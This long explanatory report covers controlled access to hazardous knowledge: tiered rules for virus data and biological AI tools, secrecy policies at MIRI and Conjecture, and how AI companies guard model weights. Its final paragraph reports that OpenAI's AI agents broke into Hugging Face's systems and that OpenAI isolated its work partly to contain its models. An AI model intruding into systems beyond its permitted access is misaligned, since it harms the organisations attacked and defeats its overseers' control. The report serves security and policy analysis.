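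Microsoft announced the scheme when it opened, so the announcement could not include figures on requests. Figures on how many applications IBBIS has granted and refused would help outsiders judge the committee only a little. As with the security checks on laboratory staff, a low refusal rate could mean that few unsuitable people apply or that the committee is too lenient. A published summary of the reasons for refusals would be more useful.

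### Why copies are a problem

Approved users receive the material itself, and IBBIS cannot watch what they do with it. The non-disclosure agreement gives them a reason to be careful, but it can be enforced only after somebody discovers a leak. The number of people who hold the material can also only grow. If IBBIS eventually approves 40 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of ever leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. The scheme therefore still depends on the committee's judgement of people, much as Los Alamos depended on vetting its scientists correctly.

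A one-in-three chance of a leak is still much better than open publication, which guarantees exposure. The risk is also less worrying for these sequences than for most such material, because they become much less useful to an attacker as screening improves. Data about how a virus spreads between people would stay useful for much longer.

### Five levels for new virus data

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose rules for data of that longer-lasting kind. They worry that AI models trained on biological data might one day help someone design a more dangerous virus, so they would control the data before AI developers can get it. They argue that this approach is relatively neglected, since most AI safety proposals concern how models are trained, who can access the finished models or what the models produce. Experimental data on viruses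 takes money and expertise to produce, while computing power and programming skill are widely available.

The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI model could learn from the data. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. Each level adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Condition for access | Main controls added |
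|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None | None, though holders may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Logs, alerts for unusual behaviour, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Accredited identity | Hardware security keys, watermarks in the data |
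| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use | A trusted research environment, decoy records, checks on typing patterns |
| BDL-4 | Variants more dangerous than the natural virus, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand | The same environment with facial recognition and a record of the data's origin |

Several of these controls address failures on the government networks. Download limits would have slowed Snowden. A decoy is a fake record that no legitimate project should need, so opening one triggers an immediate warning, without an auditor having to notice one suspicious search among thousands. Confidential computing, a BDL-3 control, uses special hardware to keep even system administrators from reading data while a program is processing it.

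Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is unfinished, so the upper levels partly depend on controls that still need research. A watermark has to survive editing without spoiling the data. Alerts for unusual behaviour need a good record of normal behaviour, which this kind of research still lacks. Keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project is also unsolved, and they think it may be impossible.

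### Bringing the code to the data

A trusted research environment lets approved users analyze data without taking copies of it. They run their programs on a secured computer system and take away only results that someone has checked. Medical researchers already work this way with patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) in the United States, among others. N3C holds health records on millions of patients. *Getting & Managing Data Access*, by O'Neil and Deacy, explains that each person must apply separately for each project and that results are formally reviewed before any export. Institutions also agree to report a leak within two business days.

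These systems typically follow the Five Safes, a framework for managing confidential data. The table shows how Bloomfield and colleagues would apply it to viruses.

| Safe | What it would mean for virus data |
|---|---|
| People | Users prove their identity in more than one way, sign an agreement and may need biosecurity training |
| Projects | The agreement limits use to projects in the public interest and forbids unduly dangerous aims |
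| Data | The system classifies data by hazard, stores only what a project needs and prefers summaries to raw sequences |
| Settings | Programs run on isolated machines that nobody can reach from the internet, with controls on what software users install |
| Outputs | A reviewer checks results for private information and for dangerous biological content before they leave |

The rules for people and projects still require someone to judge an applicant. The settings and the output check limit what a wrongly approved applicant can take away, which the IBBIS scheme cannot do.

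AI makes the output check harder. A medical researcher usually wants to take away a table of averages, but an AI developer wants the trained model. One developer interviewed for a separate study of biological AI tools described such a tool as a condensed form of its training data. A model that left the system could therefore carry much of the data's hazard. For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid exporting raw models trained on highly hazardous data. Scientists could still use such a model inside the system, but they could not freely share it or build on it elsewhere, and other laboratories would find it harder to check their results.

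Checking results for biological danger also takes more expertise than checking them for privacy. A privacy reviewer can often apply a simple rule, such as refusing any table that describes fewer than a certain number of patients, but deciding whether a result would help someone make a virus more dangerous takes a specialist, who then learns the result. An approved user can also remember a short finding without exporting anything. Research environments have handled health records at large scale, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that these examples do not include the largest AI training runs, which may need dedicated computers or a partnership with a big cloud company.

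### What the evidence from AI models supports

The proposal assumes that a model trained without certain data will lack the corresponding abilities. Some evidence for this comes from developers who deliberately left out data on viruses. A version of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when it was trained without viral proteins. Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, was trained without the viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and it did poorly at predicting how changes to human viruses would affect the viruses' ability to survive and multiply.

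Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then trained Evo 2 further on the missing kind of data, sequences from viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting other human viruses that it had not seen and at identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that could evade immunity. This supports the claim that the data matter. It also means that leaving data out gives little protection if both the model and the data are freely available, since anyone with enough skill can add the data back.

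These results are test scores, and doing well on a test is far from designing a working virus. They also come mostly from plain sequence data, which the proposal puts at BDL-1. The strictest controls apply to functional data, meaning experimental results that link changes in a virus to changes in what it does. Bloomfield and colleagues think such data are especially useful to a model because cells are too complicated for sequences alone to reveal much about traits like transmissibility. That is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis and point out that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can work out function from public sequences, restricting functional data would achieve much less, and the levels would need revision.

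The proposal's most obvious limit is that it covers only newly created data, because nobody can recall what thousands of laboratories have already downloaded. Its value therefore depends on how much of the dangerous functional data still has to be produced, which Bloomfield and colleagues don't estimate. The case for acting early is that data must be restricted before they are published, and a government that waits for proof of danger will usually find that the data are already online.

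### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules for assigning data to levels and revisit them regularly. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying projects itself.

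The design responds to complaints about earlier research rules, including conflicts of interest on university committees. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral arbiter, neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders. They also want the rules to bind privately funded laboratories, which the July 2026 US policy on dangerous experiments does not do.

The most ambitious aim is objectivity. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for requiring scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, since honest people can easily disagree. But they use the same phrase to define BDL-1 to BDL-4, as data "reasonably anticipated" to let an AI system learn certain things. They recognise that this wording is inadequate for a regulation and want the board to translate it into named virus families, types of data and quantities,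 so that a laboratory could look up the level of its data. Such rules would be easier to follow and to appeal against, but a list of exactly which data the government considers most dangerous would create some attention hazard.

Committees of NIH employees decide who may see genetic data about individual people. Scientists have complained that these committees can take months and that some of their decisions seem arbitrary, obscure or aimed at research the committees dislike. There is little or no opportunity to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues would guarantee fast decisions on both classification and access, with appeals to an independent body like those that already review some federal agencies' decisions. They don't say how many days a decision should take. There would also have to be a rule for missed deadlines. If requests were then approved automatically, an overworked committee could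 release hazardous data by default, while automatic refusal would leave applicants no better off than now.

### Controlling the tools as well

Even if the training data are controlled, somebody has to decide who may use the finished model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), an NTI report, proposes four levels of risk for such tools. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at the lowest level, and a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new experiments is at the highest.

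The conditions also depend on how much of the tool a user gets. Someone who downloads a full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot get it back. Someone who uses it through an application programming interface (API) sends requests to a copy on the developer's computers, and the developer can monitor and refuse those requests. This works like a trusted research environment for models. The developer can therefore safely be less strict about who gets API access, and Carter and Butchello set the conditions accordingly.

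| Risk of the tool | To download the full model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Open to anyone | Open to anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate user | Open to anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate user |
| High | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, a developer needs little more than a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To accept the user's reason for access, the developer should also confirm the person's identity, for example by video call, and look for signs of a scientific career, such as publications. To verify a specific project, the developer needs documents or a conversation with a colleague who knows the plans. Carter and Butchello point out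 that DNA manufacturers often go further with risky orders by asking for signed approval from a biosafety officer. They argue that developers can ask for less because a design on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

An API can also make a tool easier to use, since many biologists lack the computers or programming skill to run a large model themselves. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it online, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the model.

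Carter and Butchello accept that decisions about who gets access will rest on "good-faith judgments". Their case studies show how easily those become judgements about acquaintances. A small foundation that shares biological datasets told them it had not needed formal checks because it had mostly worked with people it already knew. It removes known pathogen and toxin sequences from its data, so the informality may do little harm. But Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform could establish a user's legitimacy through membership of an existing research community, and consider this especially suitable for high-risk tools. Membership is better evidence than a good impression because somebody can check it, but it would not have excluded Ivins or Fuchs, who were respected members of their research communities.

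Several people interviewed for the framework warned that formal criteria have a different bias, favouring well-known, well-funded institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They asked for flexibility, and one wanted applications assessed by a person rather than by automated checks. Bloomfield and colleagues want to leave little room for discretion, because it produces arbitrary decisions. These aims conflict, and the case for fixed criteria is stronger for more dangerous material. For tools of low or medium risk, an API reduces the conflict, because a developer who can monitor and refuse requests can more safely admit an applicant with unusual credentials.

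The two proposals also affect each other. If governments control the data needed to make a model dangerous, developers can release more models openly with less worry. This works only with new data, because the viral sequences that Evo 2's developers left out of its training data are still easy to find.

### Delay in an outbreak

The COVID-19 pandemic suggests how access controls might fail. A University of Virginia academic who generally admires the proposal examines this case in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists openly shared the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and vaccine designers at Moderna and BioNTech were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic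 in March. Much of that research linked changes in the virus to changes in its behaviour, so it might have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose removing the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but the decision to do so could come too late. In January 2020, nobody knew that the COVID-19 outbreak would become a pandemic. An expert panel might not have met at all, and if it had, it would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before it had good evidence. Even a modest delay might have slowed vaccines and tests.

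The objection is weaker for the genome than for the later experiments. A genome without experimental results would normally be BDL-1, where users mainly must accept monitoring and limits on downloads. GISAID, a database that laboratories used heavily to share coronavirus genomes, already required users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Moderna and BioNTech would have been easy to approve. Researchers whom no committee had thought of would have been the most likely to lose time. The commission on the September 11 attacks found the same weakness in need-to-know.

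To avoid waiting for the panel, a rule could lift restrictions on a new virus automatically when health authorities confirm that it is spreading among people, unless the board votes to keep them. Governments could also accredit vaccine and diagnostic laboratories in advance so that they get access quickly. Under an automatic rule, however, data released in the first weeks would stay public even if the outbreak soon ended, and they might include the results that the upper levels exist to protect. For BDL-4 data, which concern variants more dangerous than the natural virus, fast access for accredited laboratories seems safer than lifting the controls.

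### Who pays for controlled access

Secure computers and expert reviewers are expensive. In Carter and Butchello's case studies, US national laboratories said they already had the computers, lawyers and staff to manage access, while smaller organisations worried about hosting costs and legal fees. One small international organisation, whose scheme looks very much like the one at IBBIS, said resources were a key challenge, including staff time to check each applicant. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared research environment so that small laboratories can comply, and user fees to support it afterwards. The initial grant would solve most of the problem, but fees high enough to cover AI-scale computing could still exclude those laboratories.

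Academic scientists also have little to gain from restricting access. The University of Virginia academic, who serves on committees that decide promotions, says in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that it took years to persuade such committees to give credit for open-source software. Most would still not count a restricted release as a meaningful contribution, and the laboratory would have to keep paying to host it. Many journals and funders also require open data. Most university laboratories could not fund an endowment and negotiate for nearly two years, as Microsoft did.

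Journals could help by routinely accepting restricted releases, as *Science* did once. But scientists would first need to agree on what deserves restriction. Diggans, quoted by the National Academies, said his experience had shown the need for "more formal norms" about what counts as a significant information hazard.

Several organisations were working on parts of tiered access in 2026. In an April memo, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2026) urged the US government to build managed-access systems for biological data, partly for security and partly because American data are scattered across incompatible databases. NTI plans to define risk tiers for models and build a demonstration platform with partners. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, has committed to a platform for its own AI tools, and Alexanian says IBBIS has discussed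 similar arrangements with other holders of hazardous data. These are voluntary efforts or requests for money, and none would require a laboratory that preferred to publish to follow the data levels.

A government platform would have the steadiest funding, but not everyone would use it. People Carter and Butchello interviewed expected some foreign scientists to struggle to take part in a platform run by the US government. One interviewee also thought scientists might hesitate to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

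## Secrecy rules in small AI safety and biosecurity groups

A secure research environment or a national review board needs money and staff that small research groups don't have. Many people who study the dangers of AI or engineered pandemics work in organisations of a few dozen people or fewer, where nobody has a security clearance or works full-time on security. They still come across ideas they think would be dangerous to publish, and they often decide whom to tell based on reputation and personal connections.

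### Reputation instead of a background check

Ahmed and colleagues found in a 2024 ethnography that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation (cited in Navaie, 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*). The community has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and funds much work on AI and pandemics. In November 2022, the movement's members learned how badly reputation could mislead them when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and best-known members, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

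Afterwards, a member of the movement's community health team, which handles concerns about people's conduct, argued that the movement's usual signs of approval were poor evidence of trustworthiness. For example, respected funders often back speculative projects, and they may decide that a project's promise outweighs their doubts about the applicant. Outsiders see the grant but not the doubts. A popular forum post or a podcast invitation reveals even less. One podcast host replied that he sometimes invites guests because they are influential, whether or not he thinks they are right.

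A clean reputation is also weak evidence, because people have many reasons to keep bad opinions to themselves. What they know may be confidential, they may have only an uneasy feeling, and complaining can start a long argument. They may also assume that everyone else approves.

It is easy to count the same favourable opinion more than once. Suppose a trustworthy person is twice as likely as an untrustworthy one to get a good reference. Three independent good references would then multiply the odds that someone is trustworthy by eight, but if all three referees are repeating what one mutual friend told them, the odds only double. The community health worker therefore suggested that people who pass on gossip also explain how they know it and who told them.

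This argument was based on experience, without any data, and it concerned trustworthiness in general, though someone can be honest about money and careless with secrets. The main remedy was to ask people who had worked with the person, which should work better than relying on a general impression but is still vetting. A more useful suggestion was to trust people for particular purposes rather than overall, which is the same idea that need-to-know applies to information.

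### MIRI stops publishing by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, studies how to prevent a catastrophe from AI systems more capable than people. In November 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most results internal. It would release a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

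MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to aim a powerful AI system at a goal, and it feared that the answers might also help people build such a system sooner. Soares illustrated the uncertainty with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes calculations more reliable but no faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to share widely. Probability theory alone doesn't let a computer recognise a cat, but it was central to discovering methods that do. If MIRI's work resembled probability theory, its dangerous uses might take years to appear, so Soares favoured potentially very long delays before release.

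He also thought secrecy would make researchers more productive. Those who expected to publish were avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues first and check its safety only before telling outsiders. As announced, the policy put the main barrier around MIRI instead of between MIRI's researchers. Oppenheimer's arrangement at Los Alamos was similar, and MIRI's policy depends just as much on having hired the right people.

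Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outside scientists, and to keep researchers elsewhere from building on its results. He thought some of these drawbacks were tolerable because few outsiders found MIRI's early work useful. That may have been true, but it weakens the case for secrecy as a safeguard, since work that nobody else can use is not yet much of a hazard.

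Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the group's move to secrecy was useful partly because it would generate data about the consequences. Outsiders have had trouble getting such data. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a commenter asked for at least a rough account of any projects too dangerous to describe, such as how many hours they had taken and whether they were still running. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI kept research closed for fear of speeding up AI, but that this was not why it published no exhaustive list of its outputs and budget. A donor reading that exchange would still struggle to tell whether a secret project had succeeded or produced nothing.

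MIRI's priorities had changed by then. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) put public communication and policy change first, although some technical research continued. MIRI does not appear to have formally ended the 2018 policy, but the policy probably matters less now, because an organisation that wants to persuade governments has to publish its arguments.

### Conjecture's written rules

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, adopted much more detailed rules within months of its founding. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This ranges from code that trains models faster to Conjecture's mere interest in a technique that others have already published. The company included such interest because revealing it could draw attention to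 the technique, a reason consistent with Bostrom's account of attention hazards.

Every project gets one of three levels:

| Level | Who may know about it | What it takes to share it more widely |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Stated groups, such as the whole company | Every project member agrees to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve |
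| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and the company cannot take it back |

Conjecture advises staff to use the private level sparingly because its boundaries are vague. Any new project that could conceivably advance AI should start as secret. Anyone may ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Staff may mention that they work on secret projects, but nothing more.

Each secret project has an access document, which lists the people who know about it and any details they may discuss more freely. Only those people can open the project's folder. To add someone, a member first asks the project leader and then gives every other member a chance to object. The coordinator settles any objection and can also veto someone everyone else accepts, but is supposed to do so only based on private information.

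Conjecture's coordinator is its chief executive, Connor Leahy, who has access to everything. In the earlier leak calculation, a coordinator like this accounted for most of the remaining risk that the whole secret would get out. Conjecture had a good reason for the role, since it wanted somebody to know about all of the research in order to plan it, but compartmentalisation cannot protect the company against a leak by Leahy.

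The company immediately dismisses anyone, including senior leaders, for an intentional leak, but not for a mistake. It promised to be particularly lenient in the policy's first months. That is sensible, because an employee who expects to lose their job over a careless remark will probably not report it, and colleagues can't limit the damage from a leak they don't know about.

### Where the rules still depend on trust

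When it published the policy, Conjecture admitted that mutual trust rested mostly on the threat of a permanently ruined reputation. It thought this threat was strong enough because the field was small. It also acknowledged that much depended on trust in senior leaders. The table separates what each rule does regardless of who is involved from what depends on someone's character or judgement.

| Rule | What it does whoever is involved | What it leaves to trust |
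|---|---|---|
| Access document | Gives investigators a short list of people who knew | People on the list must keep quiet outside work |
| Restricted folders | Keep other staff from opening the files | Whoever manages the folders must not misuse them |
| Approval of new members | Stops one member from quietly adding a friend | The coordinator settles disputes |
| Consent to release | Stops one enthusiast from publishing alone | Members choose which outsiders to consult |
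| Dismissal | Sets the same penalty for everyone | The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional |

Keeping an access document may be the most valuable of these rules. When the FBI lost its two best KGB sources in the 1980s, it could not establish which of its employees had known about them. A start-up with an up-to-date list could check in minutes who had known a secret.

Conjecture also tells staff to share secrets aloud and, where possible, keep them out of messages and documents. This leaves less for a thief to copy, but also less for an auditor to examine. The company may log who opens which folder, but it kept its computer security measures confidential. The published rules do not require anyone outside the company to look at such logs.

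If Leahy comes under suspicion, the next executive in line, who normally reports to him, investigates. The company would therefore have good reason to use the outside review that the policy allows but does not require. Staff sign non-disclosure agreements that repeat the policy, but the leadership can rewrite the policy at any time. Critics raised this concern about Leahy in particular because he had helped found EleutherAI, which develops AI openly, before he set up a company with some of the field's strictest secrecy rules.

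Conjecture planned to review the rules every quarter and hoped other organisations would copy them. It later said that many people had supported the idea but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* was still on Conjecture's website in August 2026, but that is only weak evidence that staff still follow it, and Conjecture does not seem to have said publicly whether they do. One reader had asked for a progress report after six months, but recognised that a good answer might give something away.

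### Bottlenecks and unanimity

Another reader worried that the coordinator would slow work down. A team that wants a colleague's help on a secret project may have to wait for a busy chief executive, who doesn't follow the project day to day, to consider the request. If this happens with three colleagues in turn, the project could finish months late even if no request is refused. The reader wanted the coordinator to commit to answering very quickly whenever a team was stuck. A named deputy who could decide routine cases would also help, but would then know nearly as much as the coordinator.

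A third reader noticed that the unanimity rule makes a secret harder to release as more people learn it. Suppose that a result is safe, and that each member and the coordinator has a 0.9 chance of recognising this. A three-member project would release it with probability 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. With ten members, the probability falls to 0.9¹¹, or 31 per cent, even though the result is just as safe and more people have examined it.

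The reader suggested that the number of approvals should rise more slowly than group size. If eight of the ten members and the coordinator had to agree, they would release the safe result 84 per cent of the time. They would still almost never release a dangerous one, provided that each person had only a 0.1 chance of misjudging it and made mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful in a team whose members chose one another and talk every day. Conjecture therefore has a reason to keep requiring consultation with outsiders before publication, even if it relaxed the unanimity rule for its own staff.

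### Disputed accounts of the strain

Conjecture expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on its staff. Most were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues, and the rules stopped them from discussing much of their work with the people they saw most. The company recognised that lonely or stressed employees are more likely to reveal secrets. It mainly tried to avoid hiring people who find secrecy difficult, but admitted that applicants often can't predict this about themselves. It also named two colleagues in whom staff could confide, and considered giving some secret projects a support person who would know only the outline of the work.

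Accounts of MIRI are more contested. In an online discussion, a critic who had worked there described a rule that researchers should not ask one another what they were working on. The critic argued that the rule hid almost nothing useful, since an outsider could learn more about AI from published papers than from finding out who had a secret project. The critic added that MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without giving details, as Conjecture does, and inferred that the rule's real purpose might have been to isolate and dominate people.

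Other commenters disagreed. One pointed out that government and military contractors work under similar rules every day. Another had the impression that many researchers chose to say nothing because it was easier than remembering what they could discuss. The critic replied that the rule had been compulsory. A third commenter read the 2018 policy as letting researchers publish without any formal process whenever all those involved thought a result should obviously be public.

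These people may have been describing different periods, and the disputed rule may predate the 2018 announcement. The claim about MIRI's motives is speculation, since an ineffective rule can easily come from excessive caution. The practical criticism is stronger, because a rule that hides very little still makes colleagues warier of each other. The comparison with government work leaves out that a contractor in a large organisation can usually find a security officer who knows the rules and is not a close friend or the head of the company. MIRI's evidence that secrecy helped people think also deserves caution, because it came from researchers' own reports, which MIRI's leaders used to defend their decision.

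### Deference in biosecurity

Researchers in effective altruism's biosecurity community have also complained that secrecy makes it harder for newcomers to learn. One argued that newcomers can't learn what is safe to discuss, because senior people disagree about it and can't explain their reasons without repeating the dangerous details. Newcomers therefore copy senior people's conclusions without learning the reasoning. Open Philanthropy, then the movement's main biosecurity funder, was especially cautious and its staff had little time for private conversations, so newcomers without the right contacts could not easily learn how its staff thought.

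Stockpiling respirators shows why the missing reasoning matters. The critic estimated that powered respirators for 80 million people, about 1 per cent of the world's population, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost roughly $8 billion a year before storage. A government would want to know which pandemic could justify that expense, and the answer may involve details that advocates refuse to discuss. One professor sympathetic to the movement's aims did not understand how its members expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

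Younger researchers had also come to treat a short list of approved projects as the whole field. One said people kept asking whether he or she would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, which can disinfect air. If five junior researchers adopt one senior person's view, their agreement isn't further evidence for it, and a mistake about what is dangerous can spread through the group unnoticed. These complaints come from a handful of people, several of them anonymous, so they don't show how common the problem is.

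The critic proposed three remedies. A manual would set out what to avoid discussing, a hotline would let newcomers text an experienced person for advice, and a private forum would let vetted members talk more fully. The manual seems the easiest. It would help newcomers who know nobody, and it could describe only broad categories and whom to ask, since a detailed list of forbidden subjects would be an attention hazard. The hotline would handle cases the manual did not cover, but whoever answered it would hear many of the field's most worrying ideas. The forum needs the most trust, because somebody has to decide whom to admit, and a single bad decision could expose everything on it.

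A grantmaker at another organisation replied that dangerous information was only one reason for the field's silence. Writing up decisions takes time, and funders worry about public relations and about offending potential donors. That objection seems right, and an organisation could easily improve by recording whether it is withholding something because of danger, lack of time or embarrassment. Only danger justifies asking newcomers to accept a conclusion without seeing the argument.

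### A committee that has to sign its reasons

In July 2026 Navaie, an academic at Lancaster University, proposed a formal procedure for AI safety researchers who want to withhold part of their work. The procedure belongs to a broader code of research conduct that makes openness the default. MIRI and Conjecture required a decision before publishing, whereas Navaie would require one before keeping something secret:

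1. The lead researcher forms a committee with a safety reviewer who had no part in the study and at least one outside expert in the subject. A company may use its own safety team as the expert when the knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named outside reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk.
2. The committee completes a five-part form. It states who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how serious the harm is, whether editing or controlled access would reduce it, what level of disclosure applies, and when or under what condition the committee will reconsider.
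3. Every member signs. If any part is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction.
4. A public log records the kinds of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the date for reconsideration and the members' names.
5. Anyone may challenge the decision. A new committee then reviews it, and at least half of its members must not have taken part in the first decision.

Under most secrecy rules, information stays secret until somebody acts to release it, and the date for reconsideration addresses this weakness. The reason for withholding the sequence of botulinum toxin H disappeared once other laboratories had tested the toxin, and a fixed date would have forced somebody to check whether secrecy was still justified. The signatures should discourage researchers from calling a result dangerous merely to hide a weak method.

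Each reviewer the procedure adds is another person who could leak the secret. Competitors can also learn from the public log that a group has found something worth hiding, which is the kind of signal Conjecture tried to avoid. A very general description in the log would reduce this risk but make the decision harder for outsiders to challenge.

Navaie describes the code as a well-specified proposal that nobody has yet validated. He tested only its scoring system, on eight papers, and did not try out the committee. In his separate pilot of ten AI safety papers, none cited independent verification of its central claim. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that using an outside reviewer would be a change for many groups.

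### What ten people could run

A group of ten could start keeping access lists in an afternoon and use ordinary file-sharing software to restrict each project's folder. It could also require two people to approve any new name on a list. Navaie's form would take a few hours for each decision, and the group could put the date for reconsidering the decision in a shared calendar. These measures take little effort and don't require anyone to judge a colleague's character.

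Compartmentalisation is harder in a small group. Staff can see who meets whom, and because most projects need several of the same specialists, two or three people will end up knowing nearly everything. The group would do better to protect one or two exceptionally dangerous items than to divide all its work. If an item is a file, the group could encrypt it and use Shamir's secret sharing to split the key among three members, so that any two could open the file together but none could open it alone.

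The outside reviewer is the most useful measure that a small group can't provide for itself. Two organisations could review each other's decisions, but they should avoid pairing with close friends, who tend to share their assumptions. The reviewer could also receive a monthly record of who had opened the restricted folders, as a basic independent audit. Navaie's most demanding version, a standing body with recorded minutes for claims that justify deploying a system, would be too much for ten people, as would finding a new committee for every appeal. Several groups could share a committee and a hotline, and a funder could pay for both. The group should also name a deputy coordinator at the start, because in a group of ten the coordinator probably has a research project to finish too.

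## Access to model weights and hazardous capabilities at AI companies

Unlike a group of ten, the largest AI companies have full-time security staff, but they also have much more to protect. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's restrictions. The leading companies usually give customers only the model's answers and keep the weights on their own computers.

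An AI company's employees might copy a model or the research behind it, while its customers might ask the model for help with an attack.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

Weights are very large files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a secure system lets out at most one megabyte per second, copying the whole model takes about 23 days, which gives someone a good chance of noticing. A ten-page note on how to train a better model is about 30 kilobytes of text, so it could be copied in a fraction of a second, and an employee could also explain it in conversation.

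In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had introduced what it called preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such limits are harder to design for a popular service. A company that sends out a billion five-kilobyte answers a day sends five terabytes, more than the whole model in the example. A cap on the company's total traffic would not reveal a theft, so the limit has to apply to individual machines or connections.

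Much of the current thinking about securing weights goes back to a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who identified 38 ways an attacker might steal weights and defined five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a company at level 1 can stop only amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals or insiders, and level 5 a state that has made the company a priority target. The speaker added that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their own laptops, though companies were increasingly confining weights to data centres.

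RAND turned to research ideas in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, count 44 ways to steal the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. These are scattered across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories, so there is no single file to lock up. The report makes compartmentalisation its central principle and sets out five levels of protection:

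- Levels 1 and 2 mostly extend ordinary company security and need-to-know.
- Level 3 adds formal classification, separated networks, and checks on insiders and suppliers.
- Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation.

The top levels resemble wartime Los Alamos, with its fences and censored mail. Groves could impose such conditions during a war, but an AI researcher who dislikes them can join a competitor and take the ideas with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which ideas justify such restrictions. Few companies could apply the strictest rules to more than a handful of projects without seriously slowing their research.

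Weights and ideas are also useful to different thieves. A rival company or a state with large data centres can use a better training method. A small group could not afford to train a leading model with it, but might be able to run stolen weights. If the fear is that a few people could cause mass harm, companies should protect the weights first.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's 2025 announcement described more than 100 security controls. One was two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve access to model weights. This covers more than the NSA's version, which controlled only entry to computer rooms. Anthropic also allowed only approved software to run on staff computers and tightened the procedure for changing its systems.

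These controls were meant mainly to stop sophisticated attackers outside government. Shortly before the announcement, Anthropic had revised its safety policy so that the security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. This was more candid than claiming protection the company could not provide, but the revised standard did not cover people much like Snowden, whose jobs give them legitimate access to the systems that hold the secrets.

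OpenAI tightened its internal rules in the summer of 2026 while developing a model called GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company isolated this work more strictly and encrypted checkpoints, the copies of the weights that it saves during training. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI restricted network access and strengthened its security logs. OpenAI was partly trying to contain the models themselves, because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Isolated machines and better logs also make theft by employees harder.

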